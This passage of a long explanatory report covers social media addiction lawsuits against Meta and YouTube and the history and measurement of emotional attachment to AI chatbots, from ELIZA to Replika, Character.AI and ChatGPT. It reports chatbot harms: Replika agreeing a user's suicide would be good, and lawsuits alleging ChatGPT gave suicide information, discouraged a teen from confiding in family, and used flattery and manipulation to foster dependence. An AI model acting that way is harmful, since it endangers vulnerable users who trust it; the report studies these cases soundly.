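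Court filings unsealed in November 2025 in lawsuits against Meta described further research, a study called Project Mercury that the company began in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that the plaintiffs quoted. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta ended the project and hid evidence of harm. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had selected misleading quotations.

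Meta could legitimately worry that participants' expectations affected their answers, but the same worry applies to every deactivation experiment, including published academic ones. The usual remedy would have been to publish the result with its limitations or run a better study. Mercury's findings point in the same direction as the 2018 and 2020 experiments. They would not have settled the question on their own, but outside researchers could have used them years earlier.

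At a trial in August 2026, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company had consistently put profits before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old woman, brought the first of these lawsuits by a young person to reach a jury. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

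Because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post, Kaley's lawyers focused on the platforms' design, including features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million, and the share of Google, which owns YouTube, was $1.8 million. The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn users of the dangers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

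Meta asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the evidence had repeatedly tied Kaley's difficulties to the content she viewed rather than to autoplay or infinite scroll (NY Daily Record, 2026). Kuhl refused on 9 June. She held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices, and noted that the jury had received repeated instructions not to consider content (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content" on it.

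Scientifically, design and content are harder to separate. Infinite scroll has no effect without posts to scroll through, and the recommendation system that selects those posts is itself part of the design. None of the studies of average effects described above isolates autoplay or infinite scroll. Deactivating an account removes the features, the content and the contact with friends all at once, much as Norway's ban on slot machines removed every feature of the machines. A better test would randomly give some users a feed that ends and change nothing else.

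Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July. Meta maintains that no single app can be blamed for teenagers' mental health, which it calls "profoundly complex". One of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it is not a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the verdict stands, but an appeals court could still overturn it on the Section 230 question.

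A second Los Angeles case, brought by two teenagers, could have shown whether another jury would agree. Meta settled with the second teenager on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*. The settlements did not determine what harmed the plaintiffs, and thousands of similar suits remain.

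The August trial, which several states had brought against Meta, also ended in a settlement, in which Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states. Ortutay reports that it also agreed to limit children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and restrict features such as "like" counts. These terms are closer to a design rule than the Los Angeles verdict is, although they bind only one company. Anyone with a test account can check whether notifications stop during school hours.

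### Liability and diagnosis

Kuhl referred to "plaintiff's harms (including social media addiction)" when upholding the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. A court can use the phrase even though no diagnostic manual does, because juries and clinicians answer different questions.

The jury had to decide whether two companies had failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's injuries. In a California civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and nine of the twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause or the main one. Kaley could therefore win even if other difficulties had also damaged her mental health. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform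 is the product*, the court did not extend product liability law, the special rules for defective goods, to social media features.

A clinician makes a diagnosis by checking whether a patient's symptoms and impairment match a set of criteria, and a patient can meet those criteria even if no company was at fault. Establishing a new diagnosis requires evidence from many patients, which a single verdict cannot provide. A verdict also gives no estimate of how many other people have been harmed.

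If the appeal court overturns the verdict because of Section 230, it will be ruling on who can be sued, which does not make Kaley's symptoms any less real. If it upholds the verdict, the ruling will not give clinicians criteria for diagnosing social media addiction in patients with the same symptoms.

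## Attachment to AI chatbots: the reports from 1966 to 2026

Accounts of emotional involvement with chatbots predate the first commercial video game. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a description of ELIZA, a program that people soon began to confide in. For the next fifty years, most writers on attachment to machines described users who were charmed, sad or embarrassed. Accounts of serious harm came after companies started selling chatbots as friends.

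### ELIZA and the secretary

ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence a person typed and turned the person's own words into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed that they were unhappy, the program might ask whether they had come because they were unhappy, although it stored no information about what unhappiness is.

Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that his program ELIZA was not human. In 1967 he told the now-famous story of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it. He took this at the time as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, but in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he told it as a warning. He wrote that he had been "startled to see how quickly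 and how very deeply" people became involved. When he suggested storing the conversations so he could read them, he recalled, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts.

The secretary's behaviour was the same in both versions, but Weizenbaum's opinion of it had changed. He did not report how many people used the program, for how long, or whether any of them missed it afterwards. A wish for privacy is also weak evidence of attachment, since few people would want their employer to watch them write a diary. His account is therefore an early report of confiding in a machine, but it does not describe anyone the machine harmed. Also in 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford saw a use for the same behaviour and proposed that a similar program could treat patients in places with too few therapists.

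### Virtual pets and robots

Bandai released the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy with a small screen, in Japan in November 1996. It beeped when its digital creature needed food or cleaning, and the creature died if its owner neglected it. Newspapers reported that children were distraught at these deaths, that schools had banned the toys and that owners had set up online graveyards. The newspapers did not count the grieving children or check on them a few months later.

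Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, spent years interviewing children and elderly people about such toys and about social robots. She argued that people become attached to a machine that prompts them to look after it. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes a 72-year-old woman, estranged from her son, who comforted a robotic seal called Paro as if it were sad too. The woman seemed to feel better, but Turkle was troubled because the robot understood nothing. This is a moral objection, which a questionnaire about the woman's mood could not settle.

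In 2003 Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman published an analysis of 6,438 posts from discussion forums about AIBO, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. Members often wrote as if the dog had feelings or intentions, but seldom as if it had rights. The study covered only owners keen enough to join a forum, and it did not look for harm. After Sony stopped repairing the original dogs in 2014, a Buddhist temple in Japan began holding funerals for them, an early case of owners mourning because of a company's decision about a product.

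### The first studies of Replika users

In 2017 the company Luka launched Replika, an app that gives each user a single chatbot to name, customise and talk to. Researchers first studied what people chose to write about it. In 2020 *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts* analysed 1,854 public reviews of the app. Many reviewers liked having someone to talk to when friends were busy, and one wrote, "I've never felt less lonely." Others found its humanlike replies "weird" or "creepy". People who review an app usually like or dislike it strongly, so the reviews could not show what a typical user felt.

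The interview studies that followed were small.

| Study | Sample | What it described |
|---|---|---|
| Marita Skjuve and colleagues, 2021 | 18 people who had already formed a friendship with Replika | Friendships that began in curiosity and deepened as users disclosed more about themselves |
| Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina, 2022 | 14 current users | Attachment among people who were distressed and short of human company |
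| Petter Bae Brandtzaeg and colleagues, 2022 | 19 people with a Replika friendship | How users understood friendship with an AI, compared with human friendship |

Skjuve's participants generally found the relationship rewarding and thought it had improved their wellbeing, though some felt it carried a stigma. Studies like these can show that such friendships exist and how they develop, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected people who had a relationship or at least still used the app. People who had deleted Replika after a week, or left because it upset them, had little chance of being interviewed.

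In a study published online in 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues looked for harm in 582 posts written between 2017 and 2021 on Replika's Reddit forum. They found emotional dependence like that seen in dysfunctional human relationships, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). A distinctive feature was what they called role-taking, in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to attend to. The Tamagotchi also created this feeling, but slot machines and news feeds normally do not.

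In the same posts, many users said the app had helped with their existing mental health conditions, and several preferred it to their friends because it listened without judging, as Scientific American reports. But when one user asked Replika whether it would be good if they killed themselves, it answered, "it would, yes". A tester could have found that failure by asking the app the same question, without a theory of attachment.

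### When companies change a companion

In February 2023 Luka abruptly removed erotic role play from Replika, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some felt that their companions had rejected them. The Replika forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

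OpenAI made a comparable change in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many ChatGPT users found warmer. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates how many people had been fond of GPT-4o, because non-paying users had already lost access to it.

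These changes are useful to researchers because the company chooses the date. If users' posts become sadder overnight, a gradual decline in their mental health is an unlikely explanation. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues used the Replika change of 2023 and the GPT-5 release this way. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products by tone, main emotion, expressions of loss and mentions of mental health, and compared the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after.

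| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The larger rise for Replika makes sense for an app sold for intimacy, but its users also lost a specific feature without warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

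Some of the negative posts about ChatGPT must have been ordinary complaints. Ingram notes in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* that some critics simply thought GPT-5 was underwhelming. The posts about loss are better evidence of attachment, but they come from people who were upset enough to write. De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and that words such as "depressed" or "can't cope" are not clinical assessments. Mentions of mental health were also rare. In an earlier Harvard analysis of the Replika change, cited in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, they rose fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

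In a survey of Replika users shortly after the change, those who thought their chatbot's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. The survey cannot show whether the distress or the perception of change came first, since people in low spirits may be quicker to feel that a companion has changed. In the forum posts, the rise in negative emotion lasted for nearly a month, but the posts alone don't show whether the users then recovered, gave up or went elsewhere.

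Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, reviewed 14 studies of AI companions that a company had changed or shut down. Some users avoided all chatbots afterwards, while others exported their old conversations, listed the companion's character traits and wrote instructions to rebuild it on another service. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) also studied how people try to recover a lost companion. It drew on more than 41,000 posts and comments from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, interviews, and a survey of 43 people.

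Rebuilding a companion is better evidence of attachment in Bowlby's sense than heavy use. These users wanted one particular character back, whereas a gambler can usually move to another copy of the same machine. Their distress at losing the character is a form of separation protest. This distress does not show that the relationship had been bad for them, since people also grieve for good relationships. The 14 studies cannot show how common such grief is, because the reviewers excluded research in which no companion had changed or disappeared. The reviewers concluded that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

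### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Megan Garcia brought the first widely reported lawsuit in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February at 14. She alleged that he had formed an intense relationship with a character on Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, and that the service's design had contributed to his death. She sued the company, its founders and Google, which had licensed its technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it supports a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish what caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard the evidence.

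Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from talking to his family and given him information about suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. ChatGPT could have given both good advice and dangerous replies over such a long exchange, so both descriptions of the conversations could be true.

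In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of the cases pending against OpenAI (Austin, *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*, 2026). In June a Canadian mother sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Over two days in October, plaintiffs filed thirteen more complaints, including eight by state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

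The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also cite its models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. A court could find the safety claims misleading without deciding how many people had become dependent. The complaints about virtual reels in Nevada were similar.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT created dependency in three of the new private cases. The three accounts differ a good deal:

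- Mathias Habib, aged 15, died by suicide. His family alleges that about three months of philosophical conversations convinced him that life was suffering.
- Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died. She alleges that months of manipulation led to "AI-induced psychosis", from which she is recovering.
- Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information, and makes a similar allegation of psychosis.

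Hill may have sought something like a bond. The other two descriptions are more about trusting what the chatbot wrote, which a person can do without being attached to it. If researchers coded all three as dependency, they would be counting at least two different problems. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, and Tech Justice Law expected the cases to join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

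The complaints are of some use to researchers even though they are untested. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is reading court documents to learn how relationships with chatbots develop, because the conversations are usually private. Unlike surveys or forum posts, complaints can quote months of messages in order. But lawyers choose the quotations, and a lawsuit usually begins only after something has gone badly wrong, so the team cannot learn from these documents how many similar conversations ended harmlessly.

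### Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and told users that the platform would close if nobody bought it (*An Update on Character.ai* (2026)).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the consumer service with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It plans to keep the service running. Adults are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts will not transfer. As of 5 December, the sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy court, which had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

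The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators are resisting the deal and that the company still faces private lawsuits and official investigations. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company, so some of the remaining allegations may never reach a jury, although states can usually keep enforcing their laws. Users face uncertainty like that caused by the earlier changes to Replika and ChatGPT, but this time they have had weeks to save their conversations.

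### Competing names

The oldest name is the "ELIZA effect", which writers were using by the 1990s for the tendency to see human qualities in simple programs. The term describes a mistake about the program rather than attachment to it. A person can make that mistake without caring about the program, and many people who love a chatbot know that it is software.

Xie and Pentina introduced "attachment" to the research on Replika in 2022, using Bowlby's theory to explain why distressed people turn to a chatbot for security. Laestadius and colleagues introduced "emotional dependence" the same year to describe a harm. Later authors have used "dependence" in other ways. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues reserve it for excessive reliance with compulsive use and the displacement of other people. *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion* (Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott, 2026), based on an analysis of 1,131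 posts and a survey of 610 people, instead describes a "positive" dependence that is created by the companion's warmth and availability and associated with better wellbeing. A headline about "dependent" users could be based on either meaning. The same paper found that users felt vulnerable partly because the company controlled the companion.

OpenAI used the term "emotional reliance" in its August 2024 safety report for GPT-4o. Testers had sent the model messages that suggested a bond, such as "This is our last day together." In October 2025 the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, defining it as signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's wellbeing or obligations. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of reliance and close to what Laestadius and colleagues called dependence.

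It is unclear who first applied the word "addiction" to chatbot use. Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn warned of "addictive intelligence" in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2024, and by 2025 users had set up recovery forums for chatbot addiction. Like the members of Goldberg's support group, these users had diagnosed themselves. Their accounts are good evidence that some people want to stop and find it hard, but they don't show how many.

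In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard hypothesized in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis, but he had no case series to support this. Journalists and forum users spread the phrase "AI psychosis" in spring 2025, after people described relatives who had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing cosmic truths to them. The phrase is not a diagnosis, and some psychiatrists dislike it because most of the reported cases involve delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking common in psychosis. It is also unclear how often the chatbot started the illness and how often it reinforced one that had already begun.

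If a woman talks to her AI companion every evening, knows it is a program, and grieves for a month when an update changes it, she is probably attached to it. She may be dependent in Abboud's positive sense, but she is dependent in Alcívar Ponce's sense only if her use is compulsive or pushes other people out of her life. Nothing about her suggests psychosis. A man who becomes convinced in a week that ChatGPT has helped him overturn physics may have no affection for it, in which case a survey of attachment would miss him.

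### Users who report benefits

Many people who write about their AI companions do not think they have been harmed. In 2025, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT analysed 1,506 of the most popular posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people with AI partners. About a quarter described benefits such as less loneliness or better mental health, while 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependence and 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts. More posters had formed the relationship while using a chatbot for something else than had deliberately sought one. Posts become popular when other members like them, so this sample will tend to favour happy stories, and one from a recovery forum would have the opposite bias.

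Some users reject the language of harm. Many of those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o objected to being called deluded or ill, and said that the damage came from OpenAI's decision to remove it. De Freitas partly agrees. He told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but that it exposes them to what the company does. Muldoon and Parke are much more critical of the industry in *Cruel companionship* (2025), but even they accept that companions may relieve loneliness.

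Users know best whether a conversation comforted them, but they are less able to judge what they would otherwise have done with the time or how the relationship affects the people they live with. Shotton also interviewed the partners of the computer enthusiasts she studied, whereas the early interview studies of Replika included only users.

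## How attachment to AI is measured, and what the studies find

Since 2025, psychologists have published at least seven questionnaires on attachment to or dependence on chatbots, and they have run the first trials in which volunteers talked to a chatbot for weeks. The questionnaires give consistent scores, but two with the same name can measure different things. The trials have found that a chatbot's design can increase attachment, but much less about whether greater attachment helps or harms people.

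### Seven new scales

Some teams started from theories of human relationships. Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University in Tokyo developed the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale through two pilot studies and a main study of 265 people, according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*. Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), in *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, and Cheng and Yu (2026) published separate scales, both called the "AI Attachment Scale". Cheng and Yu wrote that no validated scale with several dimensions existed.

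Three teams set out to measure dependence on AI. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) covers both practical and emotional reliance on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of Chinese college students. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) aims for a short scale that leaves out time spent and use for tasks.

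In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 emotionally involved users and used what they heard to write questions for the seventh scale, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI).

| Scale | Construct | Items | Factors | Sample | Reported validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale | Anxious or avoidant way of relating to AI | 7 | Anxiety; avoidance | 265 people in the main study (team in Japan) | Two pilot studies before the main one |
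| LLM-D12 | Dependency on language models | 12 | Instrumental; relationship | 526 adults, UK | Factors found in half the sample and confirmed in the other half |
| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | Dependence as a technology addiction | 20 | Uncontrollability; withdrawal; mood modification; negative impacts | 547 and then 687 students, China | Factors confirmed in the second sample; scores correlate with loneliness and social media addiction |
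| HAABI | Emotional bond, whether good or bad for the user | 20 | Emotional realism; separation anxiety; emotional investment; romantic intimacy | 673 users, China | Factors confirmed; scores differ between groups expected to differ |
| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale | Emotional dependence only | 5 | One | 5,855 people (team in Hong Kong) | Same structure for both sexes and across school stages |
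| AI Attachment Scale (Kasturiratna and Hartanto) | Attachment to AI | 15 | Emotional closeness; social substitution; normative regard | 1,259 people in five studies, Singapore and US | Scores stable on retesting |
| AI Attachment Scale (Cheng and Yu) | Attachment to AI | 15 | Emotional support; separation distress; secure base | 531 and then 375 people (team in South Korea and China) | Factors confirmed in the second sample |

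Most of this validation tests whether a person's answers to one set of questions agree with their answers to another. The mock scale of addiction to offline friends also passed this kind of test.

The factors also depend on whom the researchers interviewed. The 52 people interviewed for HAABI were all between 18 and 35. Of these, 45 were women and 35 described their AI as a romantic partner, so it isn't surprising that romantic intimacy became one of the four factors. A team that had interviewed retired men or teenage boys might have written a different questionnaire.

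### The same name for different things

The two AI Attachment Scales have the same number of items and factors, but the factors differ. Cheng and Yu's secure base and separation distress factors come straight from Bowlby's theory. Kasturiratna and Hartanto's social substitution factor is about using AI in place of human contact, and their normative regard factor is about treating AI with respect or moral consideration, as the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) explains. A philosopher who thinks AI might deserve moral consideration could score high on normative regard without ever having confided in a chatbot. To interpret a five-point rise in AI attachment, a reader would need to know which scale the researchers used.

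Individual items show how much the constructs differ. *Beyond Overlap*, a study of how people include AI in their sense of self, quotes one from Yang and Oshio's scale: "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." Someone who agrees is anxious about the relationship and wants more from it. The same study measured "AI identity" with nine items on emotional energy, relatedness and dependence. A programmer who enjoys working with AI might agree with one of these, "Thinking about myself in relation to AI, I feel energized". A scale for Character.AI users includes "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available", which concerns a possible loss and could be true of any product a person likes.

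Yang and Oshio kept anxiety and avoidance, the two dimensions psychologists use to describe adults' attachment styles. These dimensions describe how someone behaves in a relationship but don't measure how strong it is. A person who is securely and deeply attached to AI should score low on both, and so should a person who isn't avoidant but has no emotional interest in AI.

The retired man described earlier chats for half an hour each evening without neglecting the rest of his life. He would probably score low for anxiety on Yang and Oshio's scale, because he is content with the chatbot as it is. He would score high on Cheng and Yu's scale if the chatbot comforts him and he misses it when it is unavailable. On the Chinese students' dependence scale, he would score high for mood modification and perhaps withdrawal, but low for uncontrollability and negative impacts. His total would be somewhere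 in the middle, which would suggest a mild addiction even though he has no trouble controlling his use.

The link between attachment and wellbeing depends on the scale. Kasturiratna and Hartanto found that people with higher scores were lonelier and more socially anxious, but also had higher positive wellbeing. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that people with higher dependence scores had lower wellbeing. These results don't conflict, because the first scale includes feeling comforted, while the second includes damage to social life and so ought to give lower scores to people who are doing well.

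### Borrowed symptoms

Many of the questions used to measure attachment to AI are adapted from work on older technologies. One of the earliest chatbot measures, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, took its 11 items from the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, according to Yankouskaya and colleagues. Another team adapted the Bergen scale for social media addiction, and a third adapted research on compulsive smartphone use. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that many studies of problematic AI use explicitly adopt the framework of behavioural addiction, though no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists.

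Chen, Wang and colleagues thought this borrowing missed distinctive features of AI use, such as handing one's thinking over to it. They interviewed 31 students who rated themselves as highly dependent and drafted 51 items in eight groups. Six of the groups, including tolerance, withdrawal and relapse, were close to those in older addiction scales. The other two, virtual intimacy (five items) and cognitive outsourcing (four items), were new.

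Neither of the new groups of items formed its own factor in the factor analysis. The remaining 20 items formed the factors of uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impacts, which could describe a problem with almost any app. This may mean that dependence on AI resembles other technology problems. But the team started with 42 items on the older themes and only nine on the new themes, so the new themes had less chance of forming a factor.

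The validation was also partly circular. The team drew on the Bergen scale when writing the items and then cited the correlation between the two scales as evidence of validity. Two questionnaires with questions about mood and withdrawal should correlate, whatever they measure.

Yankouskaya and colleagues avoided addiction criteria because people who turn to AI for efficiency or emotional support are not necessarily ill. They wrote 26 new items and kept 12. Six concern reliance on a language model for decisions and mental tasks, and six concern treating it as a companion. Separate scores are useful because a single total would hide which kind of dependence a person has, and the young Americans who called themselves dependent in Milton and colleagues' study mostly meant practical reliance.

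Widely quoted counts can also depend on how a study defines dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which researchers used their own questionnaire and classified 76% as having "light to moderate dependence". A category that includes three in four users is too broad to identify people who need help.

### Is "intensity" one thing or two?

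The item about being sorry if chatbots disappeared has almost the same wording as one Ellison and colleagues used about Facebook in 2007. In 2026, Yutong Zhang of Stanford University and colleagues adapted the Ellison team's Facebook Intensity Scale for *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of Character.AI users published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

The chatbot version has seven items. Five are statements about routine, pride, feeling out of touch and regret. The other two ask how long the person chats each day and how many chatbots they feel comfortable discussing private matters with. Critics of the Facebook scale had suspected that it mixed how much people use a product with how much they care about it. Zhang's team tested this by comparing a statistical model of the answers that assumed a single factor with one that assumed separate factors for behaviour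 and attitude.

| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 161.70 | 100.66 | Lower |
| Comparative fit index | 0.96 | 0.98 | Higher |
| Root mean square error of approximation | 0.10 | 0.08 | Lower |

The two-factor model fitted significantly better, but the factors correlated at 0.88, so they shared about 77% of their variation. The study's main results were also much the same either way, so the team used a single score, which had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86.

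That was reasonable for their purpose, but it would be a poor way to find people at risk. Someone who spends three hours a day writing fantasy stories with chatbots may care little about any of the chatbots, while someone else may be devoted to a character they talk to for ten minutes. The question about private matters is an especially awkward measure of attachment. A user who confides in nine or more chatbots gets the top score of six, while a user who confides in only one gets two. Bowlby's attachment is a bond with a particular individual, so the scoring for this item is almost backwards.

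### Does any of this amount to attachment?

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and colleagues examined 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. They looked for the four functions of an attachment bond (closeness, safe haven, secure base and distress on separation) and, separately, for the loss of control and real-world harm that would indicate an addiction. The studies showed that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but not that the bonds were attachment in the strict sense or a distinct addiction (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

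Impram told Dolan that the literature often uses "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for "very different experiences". The reviewers also objected to treating a physical robot, a scripted chatbot and a modern language model as one technology. For example, an owner can hold a robot seal but can't discuss a divorce with it, as they could with a language model.

The detailed logs of the review's original database search were lost, so the team checked every study against published records. They removed a doctoral dissertation and a healthcare survey, added a study they had overlooked, and describe the final set as non-exhaustive. Without the logs, nobody can repeat the search to see which other studies it found and why the team left them out. The review's claim about the literature as a whole is therefore less secure than its criticism of loose definitions, which readers can check against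 any of the 12 papers. The search also stopped at the end of 2025, before several of the scales in the table appeared.

Attachment to AI could still exist even though 12 studies failed to find it. A study that doesn't measure whether a chatbot helps someone face unfamiliar situations can't show that it serves as a secure base. Later scales could help. According to Chen, Xue and colleagues, Hu and colleagues built a 2025 measure around all four attachment functions. Researchers would still need to show that the same AI serves all four functions for the same person, because a sample's averages can be high on all four even when different users score high on different functions.

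Some features of attachment are common among people who are already emotionally involved with AI. Chen, Xue and colleagues interviewed 52 users recruited because they had an emotional connection to AI. Of these, 33 described distress when their AI was unavailable or lost its memory, and 20 confided in it, often when they were upset. Because of how the users were recruited, the figures don't show how common these features are among ordinary users.

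The scales could also be useful even if attachment to AI never meets the strict definition, just as psychologists have usefully measured loneliness for decades although it isn't a diagnosis. Chen, Xue and colleagues argue that classic attachment theory assumes a conscious human partner and so may miss what is new about AI. Their main example is emotional realism, which means experiencing the AI's care as genuine while knowing that it is a program. A questionnaire about spouses or parents would not include an item on this. About a quarter of the interviewees expressed an understanding that the AI was a program, while others, or the same people, spoke of it as conscious.

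A scale can therefore be useful even if its name is wrong. Cheng and Yu's scores may track changes in how much comfort people get from chatbots, whether or not comfort plus distress at separation should be called attachment. The name becomes a problem when a journalist or an official reads "attachment" as a clinical finding.

### The OpenAI–MIT trial

Scales can describe users, but it takes an experiment to show with much confidence how a chatbot affects them. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* summarises two studies of ChatGPT and emotional wellbeing that researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025. One analysed real-world use. The other, led by Cathy Mengying Fang of MIT, was a randomized trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks.

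The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or whatever the participant liked). Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The problematic use questionnaire was the scale based on gaming disorder, and the emotional dependence scale had been written for relationships between people.

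On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. People who are lonely when they join a study often feel better a month later anyway. A group without a chatbot would have shown how much of the change happens without one.

The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to leave them less emotionally dependent, which counts against the idea that talking about feelings leads to dependence. The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

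In the study's most publicized result, people who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. The finding therefore has the same weakness as a correlation in an ordinary survey, although it comes from a trial.

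### Turning up the warmth

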